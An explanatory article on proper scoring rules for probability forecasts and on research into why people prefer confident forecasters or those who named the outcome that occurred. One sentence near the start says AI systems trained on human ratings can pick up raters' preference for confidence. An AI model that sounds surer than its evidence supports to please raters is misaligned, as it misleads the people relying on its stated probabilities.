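# Why people's impressions of forecast quality diverge from proper scores

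## How probability forecasts are scored, and what people look for instead

A probability forecast states how likely an event is as a percentage, such as a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow or a 20 per cent chance that a borrower will default. Weather services, doctors, financial analysts and political forecasters all issue such forecasts. People can use them to weigh the chance of an outcome against its harms or benefits. For example, a patient considering an operation can do this if told that it has an 80 per cent chance of success, but not if told only that it "should succeed".

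A single forecast of 70 per cent cannot simply be right or wrong, because the event either happens or it does not. Statisticians therefore use scoring rules, formulas that turn each forecast and its outcome into a number, and average these numbers over many forecasts. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

People who judge forecasts informally often rank forecasters differently than proper scores do. They tend to favor forecasters who sounded sure, favored the outcome that occurred, or gave a good explanation. Psychologists disagree about why. This now also matters for AI, because developers train AI systems partly on human ratings of their answers, and the systems can pick up raters' preference for confidence.

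### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The most widely used scoring rule comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who published it in 1950. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Brier as the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". If p is the stated probability and y is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), the Brier score for one forecast is (p − y)². A forecaster's overall score is the average of these squares, and ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (the worst possible).

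A few lines of algebra show that the rule is proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that the event has probability q, but states p. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it does not, and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster has no control over q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so stating a probability above or below q makes the expected score worse.

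A simpler rule looks just as fair. Give forecasters credit equal to the probability they put on whatever happened: 0.7 for saying 70 per cent when the event occurs, 0.3 when it does not. This is the linear score, and its expected value is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p.

If q is above one half, 2q − 1 is positive, so the expected credit keeps rising until p reaches 100 per cent. A forecaster who believes 70 per cent expects 0.58 for saying so and 0.70 for claiming certainty. The linear score is equivalent to grading people by the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. Asking how far off forecasters were on average sounds sensible, but those who expect to be graded this way do best by claiming more certainty than they have.

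The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so again lower is better. It is also proper, because the expected score, −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), is lowest at p = q. Among websites where the public posts probabilities on future events, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

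The Brier and logarithmic scores differ in practice mainly when forecasts are near certainty. Under the Brier score, saying 99 per cent when the true chance is 95 carries the same expected penalty as saying 54 when the true chance is 50. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty for the first error is about thirteen times as large as for the second, and a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) defends this by comparing the forecaster to a gambler who stakes the whole bank on the wrong outcome and is out of the game.

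Infinitely many other proper scores exist. No forecaster can expect to gain under any proper score by misstating a belief, but the scores do not always agree on which forecast is better. MacKay imagines a football match between Brazil and Ghana. One forecaster gives Brazil 50 per cent, a draw 30 and Ghana 20. A rival gives Brazil 55, a draw 45 and Ghana 0. Brazil wins. The logarithmic score ranks the rival higher because the rival gave the actual result a higher probability. The Brier score ranks the rival slightly lower because, with three outcomes, it also counts how each forecaster spread the remaining probability. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scores can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. There is therefore no single proper score against which to judge popular impressions of forecasts.

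After a single yes-or-no event, every strictly proper score gives the better mark to whoever put the higher probability on what happened. A listener who sees a stock rise and gives more credit to the adviser who said 95 per cent than to the one who said 70 is therefore ranking them as the Brier score would. The listener's ranking departs from the score's only when the listener combines results from several forecasts to judge an adviser's record.

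### Calibration and resolution

One way to judge forecasters is by their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. In the example Yates (1982) gives in *External Correspondence*, a weather forecaster predicts a 60 per cent chance of rain on each of a set of days, and it rains on 60 per cent of them. Overconfidence is a failure of calibration in which the stated probabilities are more extreme than the observed frequencies.

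Calibration is easy to achieve, though. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30 per cent every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Bröcker (2018) notes in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that the long-run frequency of an event is always a reliable forecast, but that few people would call it informative. The daily 30 per cent forecasts lack resolution, which means they do not separate rainy days from dry ones.

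Forecasts can also have resolution without calibration. Yates describes an analyst who gives an even multiple of ten per cent (0, 20, 40 and so on) on every day that the Dow Jones average goes on to rise, and an odd multiple (10, 30, 50 and so on) on every other day. The numbers make no sense as probabilities, but anyone who worked out the pattern could use them to predict every rise and make a lot of money.

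The average Brier score splits neatly into these parts, in a form that the meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out in 1973:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall frequency of the event. For the rainy town it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, the score of someone who always states that frequency. The other two terms are calculated by grouping the forecasts by the number stated. Resolution is the average squared distance between the event's frequency in each group and f. Calibration error is the average squared distance between the number stated for each group and the event's frequency in that group. Bröcker shows that every strictly proper score, not only Brier's, can be split into terms of this kind.

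The uncertainty term can mislead anyone who compares raw scores. Yates imagines two diagnosticians with different pools of patients. The first has a Brier score of 0.13 and the second 0.23, but only 10 per cent of the first's patients had the disease, against 45 per cent of the second's. Stating the base rate for every patient would have scored 0.09 in the first, easier pool and 0.2475 in the second. The first diagnostician did worse than that simple policy despite having the better raw score, and the second did slightly better than it. Even a reader who knows the formula can therefore rank two forecasters the wrong way round if they answered different questions.

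Yates also thought that researchers paid too much attention to calibration and too little to the ability to tell one case from another, which the paper treats as the core of forecasting skill. People can be right to prefer an overconfident adviser to a calibrated one. An adviser who always says 95 per cent and is right 85 per cent of the time is overconfident, but has a Brier score of 0.1375, which is better than the 0.21 of a perfectly calibrated adviser who always says 70 per cent.

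### Two advisers and ten stocks

The case is different when the bold adviser has no extra information. Suppose two advisers each forecast whether ten stocks will rise or fall. They favour the same outcome for every stock and are right about seven, but one always gives the favoured outcome a 70 per cent chance while the other always gives it 95 per cent.

The cautious adviser scores 0.09 on each of the seven successes and 0.49 on each of the three failures, an average of 0.21. The bolder adviser scores 0.0025 on each success and 0.9025 on each failure, an average of 0.2725. A forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25, so the bolder adviser, despite being right seven times out of ten, has done worse than someone who said 50 per cent every time. Since the two advisers favour the same outcome every time, their resolution is the same, and all of the 0.0625 difference between their scores is calibration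 error, equal to the square of the gap between 95 and 70 per cent.

The bolder adviser has the better score on seven of the stocks, by 0.0875 each, and the cautious adviser has the better score on the other three, by 0.4125 each. Anyone who counts how often each adviser came closer will find the bolder one ahead, seven to three. But the cautious adviser has the better average score, because the gap on each failed call is almost five times the gap on each successful one. The bolder adviser would have the better average only if more than 82.5 per cent of their shared calls came right.

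The table adds two more advisers who also get seven calls right. One claims certainty every time. The other gives a probability of 90 per cent for five stocks and is right about all of them, then gives 55 per cent for the remaining five and is right about two.

| Probability given to the favoured side | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Linear credit (higher is better) |
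|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50 per cent | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Always 70 per cent | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Always 95 per cent | 0.2725 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Always 100 per cent | 0.30 | infinite | 0.70 |
| 90 per cent on five, 55 on five | 0.136 | 0.41 | 0.695 |

The adviser who varies the probabilities is far ahead under both proper scores. That adviser knows which calls are safe and which are close to guesses, and the client can see this from the probabilities. The adviser who is always certain has the best linear score. The last four rows all have the same number of right calls. With only ten stocks, luck can put the worse of two similar forecasters ahead.

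Even when people read the Brier column correctly, the way they reward scores can encourage dishonest forecasts. MacKay, whose mathematics department at York runs prediction tournaments for football championships, warns against a winner-takes-all prize. A forecaster in second or third place with a few matches left has a reason to claim near-certainty instead of giving honest probabilities, since only a lucky gamble will bring first place. For the same reason, a weather forecaster's bonus has to rise in proportion to the score rather than start at a threshold. Clients who keep only their top-ranked adviser are also running a winner-takes-all contest, even if they rank the advisers by a proper score.

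### The receiver's view

All of this describes how a statistician would grade forecasts. Yates, Price, Lee and Ramirez (1996), in *Good probabilistic forecasters: The "consumer's" perspective*, studied how the people who receive forecasts judge forecasters, rather than how well the forecasters anticipated events. They reported four findings, each showing a different way in which these judgements depart from the Brier score.

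Receivers put heavy weight on categorical correctness, meaning whether the forecast favoured the outcome that occurred, regardless of the probability it gave. By that standard, if a stock rises, a forecast that gave the rise a 51 per cent chance is a success and one that gave it 49 per cent is a failure. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.2401 and 0.2601, and both are far from the 0.0001 that a 99 per cent forecast would receive. Dietvorst's much more recent *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* similarly reports that people put being right ahead of minimising their expected error.

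Yates and colleagues also found that people attend to how extreme the stated probabilities are, so receivers may prefer one of the two stock advisers even though they tie at seven. They proposed that people prefer forecasters who go close to 0 or 100, and *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) later supported this hypothesis with experiments on fictional financial advisers. It is reasonable to look for extremeness, because someone who can tell winners from losers will give numbers far from the middle. Among calibrated forecasters, the more extreme ones are therefore better. But extremeness is misleading when a forecaster gives extreme numbers without the knowledge to justify them.

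Forecasters encourage receivers to read forecasts near 50 per cent as a sign of ignorance. In an experiment that Yates reported in 1982, people tended to give forecasts of 50 per cent when they felt they knew little about an event, but how much they felt they knew was only minimally related to how good their forecasts were. A receiver who hears "50 per cent" and concludes that the speaker feels uninformed will often be right, but will learn little about the forecast's accuracy. Not all receivers prefer highly confident forecasts. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people given to reflective thinking rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones.

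The receivers in the 1996 study also wanted good explanations, which the Brier score does not measure. It uses only the forecast probability and the outcome. Two advisers who both give an event a 70 per cent chance get the same score, even if one has read the company's accounts and the other has a hunch. Wanting an explanation is reasonable when the record is short, because ten outcomes are weak evidence of skill, and an explanation may show whether a method will still work next year. But a fluent speaker can also give a convincing explanation for a bad forecast.

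The last finding is that the way the record was displayed swayed people's appraisals. Layout cannot affect a score, which depends only on the pairs of forecasts and outcomes. The ten stocks suggest how it could affect an impression. If they are listed row by row, the bolder adviser is closer to the truth in seven rows. Grouping them by the number stated reduces the same record to a single line, "said 95 per cent ten times, right seven times", which makes the overconfidence hard to miss. Of the four findings, this one is the hardest to reconcile with the view that receivers apply a settled standard of their own. If rearranging the same facts changes who looks better, then some of the gap between impressions and scores comes from the difficulty of reading a record rather than from what people want in a forecaster.

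The four findings show what people respond to, but not why. One explanation is that people use a confidence heuristic, taking a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge and accuracy. If so, they want much the same thing as the statistician but judge it by the wrong cue, and clear evidence about a forecaster's accuracy should change their minds. A rival explanation is that people judge by categorical correctness, considering only whether the forecast came true. More evidence would then help less, because a complete record of the two stock advisers still shows seven right calls each. A third possibility is that people are judging the forecaster's explanation, and treat the number as a detail of it.

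Receivers may also not be making a mistake. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three kinds of goodness: consistency, the match between a forecast and what the forecaster really thinks; quality, the match between forecasts and events; and value, the benefit to somebody who acts on the forecast. Proper scores measure quality in a way that gives forecasters a reason to report what they really think. Someone choosing an adviser may care mostly about value, and a Brier score averaged over every question can be a poor guide to it.

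These explanations differ on two factual questions. The first is whether people dislike uncertainty itself or only speakers who sound hesitant about it. The second is whether people who can see a forecaster's track record stop being impressed by confidence the record does not support.

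## The view that people take confidence for knowledge

Most people who take advice cannot check what the adviser knows. A client may not know whether an analyst has understood a company's accounts, but can hear how confident the analyst sounds. A client who judges the analyst's knowledge by that confidence is using the confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb that saves effort and is reasonable to use if it gives the right answer often enough.

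Psychologists reached this idea in two ways. Thomas and McFadyen (1995), in *The confidence heuristic*, used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people do, to work out when people do better by deferring to the more confident person. Price and Stone wanted to explain why people like overconfident forecasters. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) note in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* that Price and Stone also chose the name "confidence heuristic", without knowing of the earlier paper.

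### Choosing between two advisers

Price and Stone ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The extreme adviser gave numbers closer to 0 and 100 and was overconfident. According to a 2001 Wake Forest University press release, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*, there were 24 stocks and both advisers predicted the same number correctly. The students therefore had no reason to think the extreme adviser was better at predicting which stocks would rise.

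Participants tended to prefer the extreme adviser in all three experiments. The linear score would also rank that adviser higher if both advisers were right more often than not. According to the press release, two thirds of the students chose to hire the overconfident adviser, but *The communication and influence of confidence and uncertainty* (Wesson, 2005) gives the split in the published paper as 74 per cent to 26.

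The second and third experiments tested possible reasons. In both, the advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed to the students. In the third, it also affected how many correct calls the students thought each adviser had made, and the students credited the extreme adviser with correct calls that adviser had not made. Both beliefs were associated with a preference for that adviser.

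Price and Stone then built a quantitative model that reproduces the basic pattern. They assumed that people expect a more confident adviser to know more and to make more categorically correct judgements.

The two advisers with ten stocks show how much difference such an assumption can make. Both were right about seven stocks, but one always said 70 per cent and the other always said 95. Suppose a client remembers the results only vaguely, and estimates each adviser's successes as halfway between the true record and the adviser's stated confidence. The cautious adviser still gets credit for seven right calls, because the record matches the stated confidence. The bolder adviser gets credit for 8.25, halfway between 7 and 9.5. If the client works out Brier scores from these remembered figures, the bolder adviser gets 0.16 and the cautious one 0.21, so the client hires the bolder adviser, whose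 real score is 0.2725. The client uses the same standard as the statistician and calculates correctly, but from the wrong count. Remembering 7.7 right calls instead of seven would be enough to produce the same choice.

Wesson found similar miscounting when people expressed their confidence in speech rather than percentages. In one experiment, 88 students imagined choosing a team-mate for a quiz. They watched three friends answer 30 general knowledge questions, and saw the correct answer after each one. One friend always sounded certain ("I'm absolutely certain it's…"), another fairly confident ("If I remember correctly…") and the third unsure. Each friend got ten questions right (33 per cent).

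| How the friend sounded | Average estimate of answers right | Students choosing this friend as team-mate | Students naming this friend most competent | Students trusting this friend least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 46.2% | 36.4% | 43.2% | 53.5% |
| Fairly confident | 41.8% | 47.7% | 45.5% | 22.7% |
| Unsure | 36.6% | 15.9% | 11.4% | 23.9% |

The students overestimated all three friends, the certain one by 13 percentage points and the unsure one by only three, as the confidence heuristic predicts. Their choice of team-mate fits the heuristic less well. The largest group picked the fairly confident friend, and more than half of the students said they trusted the certain friend least. Many people seem to take confidence as a sign of accuracy but are wary of somebody who shows too much of it.

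The students' choices may also have shaped their estimates, instead of the other way round. Wesson asked for the estimates last, and on average the students credited whichever friend they had picked with the most right answers. Those who chose the certain friend put that friend's success rate at 57 per cent, compared with 38 per cent among those who chose the fairly confident one. People who have just made a choice have a motive to remember the record in its favour. Price and Stone's link between perceived accuracy and preference is open to the same doubt, but their finding that confidence itself inflates the count is not.

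### Why 90 per cent appeals more than 70

People prefer extreme forecasts even when they are not comparing two people. In *Why is p = .90 better than p = .70?*, Keren and Teigen (2001) showed participants pairs of probabilities and asked which was more informative. Nakamura (2007), in *Why is "Quite Certain" More Informative Than "Slight Possibility"?*, describes four experiments, the first of which gave no context for the numbers. Participants picked 90 per cent over 70, 20 per cent over 40, and 90 per cent over 10, although 90 and 10 are equally far from 50 per cent.

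Keren and Teigen concluded that people search for "definitive predictions". They want a forecast to point to a single outcome, and a probability near 0 or 100 does this more clearly than one near 50. A high probability also indicates what will happen, rather than only what won't. Keren and Teigen regarded this as a lay theory of probability, like people's untrained ideas about how objects move.

They also had a more practical explanation, which is that extreme numbers distinguish more sharply between cases. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) take this up in *Cheap talk and credibility*. An adviser who gives one stock a 90 per cent chance of rising and another 10 per cent has told the client which to buy, while one who says 55 and 45 has barely separated them. If the numbers are calibrated, this sharpness is resolution. Sah and colleagues add that the form of the question matters. A forecaster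 who is asked whether next year will be warmer than this one can stand out only by giving a probability close to 0 or 100 per cent, but if asked how much warmer it will be, the same forecaster can be very confident of a small change.

Some participants in the 1996 study by Yates and colleagues disliked moderate forecasts, for two different kinds of reasons. According to Wesson's account, one participant had no use for them because anyone can say they do not know, and another took them as a sign of incompetence. Only the second participant was using the confidence heuristic, since the first complained about the forecast and drew no conclusion about the forecaster. Recording only which adviser people prefer does not distinguish these reactions, which is why Price and Stone's questions about knowledge and correct calls matter.

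Nakamura argues that the preferences Keren and Teigen found could be rational. On this account, a forecast is informative to the extent that it departs from what the listener already believed. If the listener's starting probability is p and the forecast is q, Nakamura measures the departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

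p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is zero when the forecast only repeats what the listener already thought, and it grows as the forecast moves away from the listener's own estimate. For a listener who starts at 40 per cent, it is 0.75 for a forecast of 90 per cent, 0.31 for 10, 0.19 for 70, 0.10 for 20 and zero for 40. These values match all three of the preferences above. A forecast of 90 per cent is more informative than one of 10 for anyone who starts below 50 per cent. Nakamura suggests that people usually start low because they assume that the events others talk about are rare.

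The evidence for this is mixed. Nakamura asked 149 Japanese undergraduates to rate how informative various probabilities were, and the formula closely fitted their ratings of numerical forecasts. But the best-fitting starting probabilities were between 0 and 5 per cent. Someone who starts that low should find 40 per cent more informative than 20, and Keren and Teigen's participants said the opposite. In a second study, 251 students imagined hearing their chances of recovering either from a cold or from a rare and serious brain disease. If informativeness depends on prior expectations, the two groups' ratings should have implied very different starting probabilities. For numerical forecasts, the students' ratings of surprise did imply different ones (96 per cent for the cold, 42 for the disease), but for their ratings of informativeness the best-fitting value was zero in both groups. So high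 numbers seem to appeal to people even when they have good reason to expect the event.

In *Is a 70% Forecast More Accurate Than a 30% Forecast?*, Bagchi and Ince (2016) studied the preference for high numbers over low ones and found that people read a 30 per cent forecast as less confident than a 70 per cent forecast. But a forecaster who gives an event a 30 per cent chance of happening also gives it a 70 per cent chance of not happening, and so is equally confident in the opposite outcome. An analyst who expects a takeover to fail can say that it has a 30 per cent chance of success or a 70 per cent chance of failure. Both statements get the same Brier score, 0.09 if the takeover fails and 0.49 if it succeeds, but the analyst will sound surer when talking about failure.

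Preferring a forecast of 70 per cent to one of 30 is harder to defend than preferring 90 to 70. A forecaster who says 90 claims to know more than one who says 70, and the claim may be true. But a forecaster who says 30 claims to know as much as one who says 70. People seem to treat a higher number as a sign that the speaker is more confident.

### When confidence is a good guide

Thomas and McFadyen's argument for trusting confidence starts from the social norm that people speak with a confidence that matches the strength of their information. If speaker and listener want the same outcome, neither gains by breaking the norm. Pulford and colleagues give the example of two friends, Ava and Ben, who are choosing between two restaurants and care most about eating together. Ben knows nothing about either restaurant, but Ava's sister has eaten at both and much preferred one. Ava will probably argue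 for that one more confidently than Ben argues for the other, and Ben is right to agree even if Ava never mentions her sister. Thomas and McFadyen proved that in such situations, following the more confident person reliably leads to the best choice for both.

Pulford and colleagues tested whether knowledge makes people confident and whether confidence makes them persuasive. In their first experiment, pairs of students tried to pick a suspect out of nine photographs. Each student had a computer-made likeness of the suspect that the other could not see, and on most trials one likeness was good and the other poor. Both did best if they agreed on the right face. In an earlier pilot study, people working alone were more confident when they had better evidence. With a good likeness, they chose the right face 73 per cent of the time, with an average confidence of 71 per cent when they did so. With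 a poor one, they nearly always chose a wrong face, with an average confidence of 38 per cent.

The effect on persuasion was strongest in two further experiments, where the pairs judged the sizes of simple shapes. In the second, the student with better evidence persuaded the partner on 85 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for the student with worse evidence. The figures were much the same whether the pairs sat face to face or typed messages from separate rooms, so the students did not need tone of voice or facial expressions to work out who knew more.

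With the photographs, only about 61 per cent of joint decisions were the best available. Pulford and colleagues think this was partly because the students could discuss features such as hairstyles and mouths, and so relied less on confidence. It is hard to give reasons for thinking that one shape is slightly bigger than another. Similarly, people in Wesson's experiments relied more on a speaker's confidence when they were less sure of the answer themselves.

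Confidence and knowledge are less closely linked outside experiments designed to bring them together. Sah and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that confidence and accuracy often rise and fall together, but that many studies have found only a weak relationship and some have found none. Following the most confident person can therefore lead people to the wrong answer. Wesson cites experiments by Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) in which pairs adopted the more confident member's answer 89 per cent of the time when it was right and 62 per cent of the time when it was wrong. In groups of five, the figures were 85 and 40 per cent, which suggests that the groups had some ability to spot a confident mistake, more than the pairs did.

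### When speakers choose how sure to sound

Price and Stone designed their experiment so that the advisers differed in confidence but were right equally often. Real advisers who are right equally often can also differ in confidence, because they can choose how sure to sound.

Suppose that half of all advisers are well informed and give correct advice 90 per cent of the time, while the other half are poorly informed and give correct advice 60 per cent of the time. The well informed sound sure 80 per cent of the time, and the poorly informed 20 per cent. Advice from an adviser who sounds sure is then correct 84 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent from one who sounds hesitant, so it makes sense for clients to go by confidence. But if the poorly informed notice this and start to sound sure as often as the well informed, both figures become 75 per cent, and clients who choose by confidence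 do no better than if they chose at random.

Pulford and colleagues accept that the heuristic does not suit every conversation. For example, they expect a customer to discount a used-car dealer's confident promise that a car will last another five years, because the dealer's interests so obviously differ from the customer's. Conflicts of interest are often harder to see. Sah and colleagues point out that many professional advisers earn money when clients buy or follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) note that advisers may also knowingly overstate their confidence because they expect to benefit from doing so.

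Even when partners shared the same interests, some people were persuasive without good evidence. In the last of Pulford and colleagues' experiments, students who were more dominant or less open to new experience won more arguments than other students when their own evidence was weak. When their evidence was strong, personality made no measurable difference. Students who more often suggested an answer first also tended to persuade their partners more often, whether their evidence was strong or weak. Suggesting an answer first was a fair sign of knowledge in this experiment, since the better-informed student did it on 73 per cent of trials, but people who know less can also speak first.

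Thomas and McFadyen expected exaggeration to work in the short run, but they expected speakers to lose their reputation once others noticed. That loss depends on listeners checking the speaker's record, yet Sah and colleagues found that the more confident an adviser was, the less interested people were in buying the adviser's past results.

In Palmeira and Heath's *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people whom a test identified as reflective thinkers tended to distrust high confidence unless the situation suggested that certainty was possible. In Price and Stone's third experiment, by contrast, people who said they enjoyed thinking were, if anything, more drawn to the extreme adviser. But the two studies measured different traits, since someone can enjoy thinking without habitually questioning a tempting first answer.

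Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one forecast to the next, and that this could outweigh a lower average. Variation is a better cue than confidence alone, as in the example of the adviser who gave 90 per cent for five stocks and 55 for the other five. But an adviser who knows nothing can also vary the numbers, and a client who never compares them with the results cannot tell whether the variation reflects knowledge.

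## The view that people ask only whether the forecast came true

Clients who check an adviser's forecasts against the results can still do so crudely. Some psychologists think that people use a probability only to see which outcome the forecast favours, and then judge the forecast by whether that outcome happened. On this view, listeners take "a 70 per cent chance of rain" to mean "it will rain" and mark it right or wrong the next day.

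This would explain why someone who remembers every result perfectly might still hire the bolder of the two advisers with ten stocks. The client counts the same number of correct forecasts for each adviser, so may choose whoever sounded surer. The bolder adviser's three failures carry no extra penalty, because the client counts a failed forecast of 95 per cent as one miss, just like a failed forecast of 70 per cent.

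### Picking the winner

Naborn and Bogard (2025) ran fifteen studies of how people judge forecasts that name a winner and a margin. Three of them used these stories:

| Contest | Forecast that named the winner | Forecast that came closer | Result | Size of the two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Smith by 9 | Jones by 1 | Smith by 3 | 6 and 4 |
| Match | Wildcats by 10 | Bulldogs by 3 | Wildcats by 2 | 8 and 5 |
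| Election that depended on the weather | Winters by 9 | Lester by 1 | Winters by 2 | 7 and 3 |

In the first, 164 people rated both pundits' forecasts. They rated the pundit who had picked Smith 0.58 standard deviations higher, a moderate effect by psychology's usual standards.

People also give some weight to the margin. In the match study, 443 people judged forecasts by two fans. Some read that the scores were for the end of the game, and others that they were for half-time, when the team ahead has not yet won. The preference for the fan who had named the leading team was weaker in the half-time version. Naborn and Bogard conclude that people weigh both naming the right side and coming close, and that the weights depend on which matters more in the situation. Elections and matches have winners, so naming the right side usually counts for more.

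The third story tested whether people reward luck. Two weeks before the election, there was a 60 per cent chance of rain on election day where most of Winters' supporters lived, and rain would have kept many of them at home. It stayed dry and Winters won. Participants preferred the pundit who had picked Winters, even though the weather may have decided the result.

In an online discussion of the paper in May 2026, one commenter objected that the story does not make clear whether either pundit had considered the rain forecast. If the pundit who picked Winters had allowed for the rain, the correct call might reflect some skill. Other comments questioned whether the preference is a mistake. Someone who has to prepare for a change of government needs to know who will win, and the margin may make no difference. People who care about the winner at full time and less at half-time seem to be responding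 sensibly to what is at stake. Naborn and Bogard allow that choosing the pundit who picked the winner might be a sensible strategy for people who care only about who wins.

One reply is that even people who care only whether a forecast came true should look at how close each forecast was when they choose whom to listen to next time. In a simulated tournament built from professional forecasts of American football games, forecasters who had picked the winner were about 4 per cent less likely to pick the next winner than forecasters who had come closer to the score. A plausible reason is that a lucky bounce in a close game can turn a right call into a wrong one but changes the size of the error only slightly. The difference is small, though, and comes from one sport. It also doesn't matter to a reader who wanted to know the result of one election and will never consult the pundit again.

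Counting right calls can also lead people to ignore useful information. Naborn and Perfecto (2022), in *How Helpful is a Coin Toss?*, offered 278 people the prediction of either a model that was right half the time or one that was right only 30 per cent of the time, and 216 chose the first. Yet always betting against the second model would win 70 per cent of the bets. Like the analyst in Yates's example who gave even numbers before the Dow rose, the second model distinguishes well between outcomes, and its predictions only need translating.

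### Near misses

If people saw forecasts only as right or wrong, a near miss would disappoint them as much as a wild one. Dietvorst tested this by asking people to rate, on a nine-point scale, how happy someone would be with predictions that were off by different amounts. In one scenario, a man bets that a die will land on 1. The average rating fell by 5.25 points between an exact hit and a miss by one, and by no more than 0.20 for each further step. About half of the participants lowered their rating only once, nearly always between the hit and the nearest miss.

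A die roll suits the right-or-wrong view because someone who bets on 1 loses as much on a 2 as on a 6. In another scenario, participants imagined predicting how many of a flower's five petals would have spots. Being off by one petal lowered their happiness rating by 2.30 points, and each further petal lowered it by at most 0.95. Only 28 per cent of participants lowered their rating just once as the error grew. Most people therefore noticed the size of the error, but each extra petal bothered them less than the one before.

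The Brier score works the other way round. Because it squares the error, each extra step costs more than the last. Dietvorst proves that when each step costs less, the best single guess is always one of the outcomes that can actually occur. The experiments concerned quantities such as petals and departure times, but the same reasoning applies to a yes-or-no event, where the possible outcomes are 0 and 100 per cent. Suppose that a listener's displeasure grows with the square root of the gap between forecast and outcome. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, the expected displeasure with a forecast of 70 per cent is

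0.7 × √0.3 + 0.3 × √0.7 ≈ 0.63.

Some listeners may judge a forecast by the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event that happens seven times out of ten, a forecast of 70 per cent has an average gap of 0.42. A forecast of 100 per cent has an average gap of only 0.30, because it is exactly right seven times out of ten. Such a listener would be happier on average with a forecaster who rounds every likely event up to a certainty.

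Participants who did better on a short numeracy test were more likely to guess the most common outcome, which suggests that poor arithmetic does not explain these guesses. In a further study, Dietvorst asked people to choose among three models that predicted the number of spotted petals on the next flower. About 61 per cent chose the model that predicted five, the most common number, and 13 per cent chose the one that predicted the average of 3.2, which could never be exactly right for a single flower.

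### The same forecast in two wordings

Yeung (2014) ran seven experiments to test whether people who know the result judge two equivalent wordings of a forecast alike. In the first, 112 Americans read about a student's forecast for a football game between University A and University B, which B won. Some read that the student had given A a 70 per cent chance of winning, and others that the student had given B a 30 per cent chance. Both forecasts have a Brier score of 0.49, but 52 per cent of those who read the forecast about A called it wrong, compared with 21 per cent of those who read the forecast about B.

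Six of the experiments asked for accuracy ratings, and in all of them a forecast seemed more accurate if it mentioned the outcome that occurred:

| Event | Participants | Scale | Rating if the forecast named what happened | Rating if it named what did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football game | 112 | 1–9 | 4.91 | 3.34 |
| Basketball game (students in Beijing) | 75 | 1–9 | 5.55 | 4.00 |
| Football game, with a different question first | 78 | 1–9 | 5.05 | 3.39 |
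| National election | 133 | 1–9 | 4.32 | 2.42 |
| Student vote on bus passes | 124 | 1–7 | 4.84 | 3.27 |
| National election, second version | 115 | 1–7 | 3.29 | 2.07 |

These results do not fit the simplest form of the right-or-wrong view. A student who gives B a 30 per cent chance expects A to win, so anyone who asked which side the forecast favoured would mark both wordings wrong. Many participants seem to have asked whether the forecast mentioned what happened. Yeung explains this with fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people rely on the rough gist of information when they can. The gist of "a 30 per cent chance that B will win" is that B may win, which matches the outcome.

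In the bus-pass experiment, the forecast was worded as either a 70 per cent chance that the proposal would pass or a 30 per cent chance that it would fail. Changing the wording moved the average rating about as much as changing the result did. Participants who read "a 30 per cent chance that it will fail" gave the forecast an average rating of 3.79 if they first learned that the proposal had passed and 3.74 if they first learned that it had failed. The Brier scores for these two cases are 0.09 and 0.49.

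One experiment tested this habit against the confidence heuristic. Two analysts had made predictions about a company that did not go public. One had said there was an 80 per cent chance that it would go public, and the other had said there was a 15 per cent chance that it would not. The analyst who said 80 per cent was slightly less wrong, with a Brier score of 0.64 against 0.7225. Of 85 participants, 50 thought that this analyst was also the more confident of the two, yet 56 said that the other analyst had made the better predictions. Participants who found the 80 per cent analyst more confident were no more or less likely than the rest to prefer the other one, so they do not seem to have been punishing overconfidence. The result depended heavily on the order in which the analysts were presented. When the analyst who said 15 per cent came first, 35 people preferred that analyst and 9 preferred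 the other. In the reverse order, 21 preferred the analyst who said 15 per cent and 20 preferred the other.

Finally, Yeung tried pointing out that the two wordings were equivalent. After rating one wording, participants read the other and said whether the two meant the same thing. About 74 per cent agreed, but the gap in ratings only narrowed from 1.22 points to 0.70, and 58 per cent of participants did not change their rating.

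One defence of the participants is that a speaker's choice of words can carry information. Someone who mentions B's chances when most people are talking about A may be hinting that B is worth watching. Yeung accepts that wordings can differ in this way but still thinks it is a problem if the same forecast gets two grades for accuracy.

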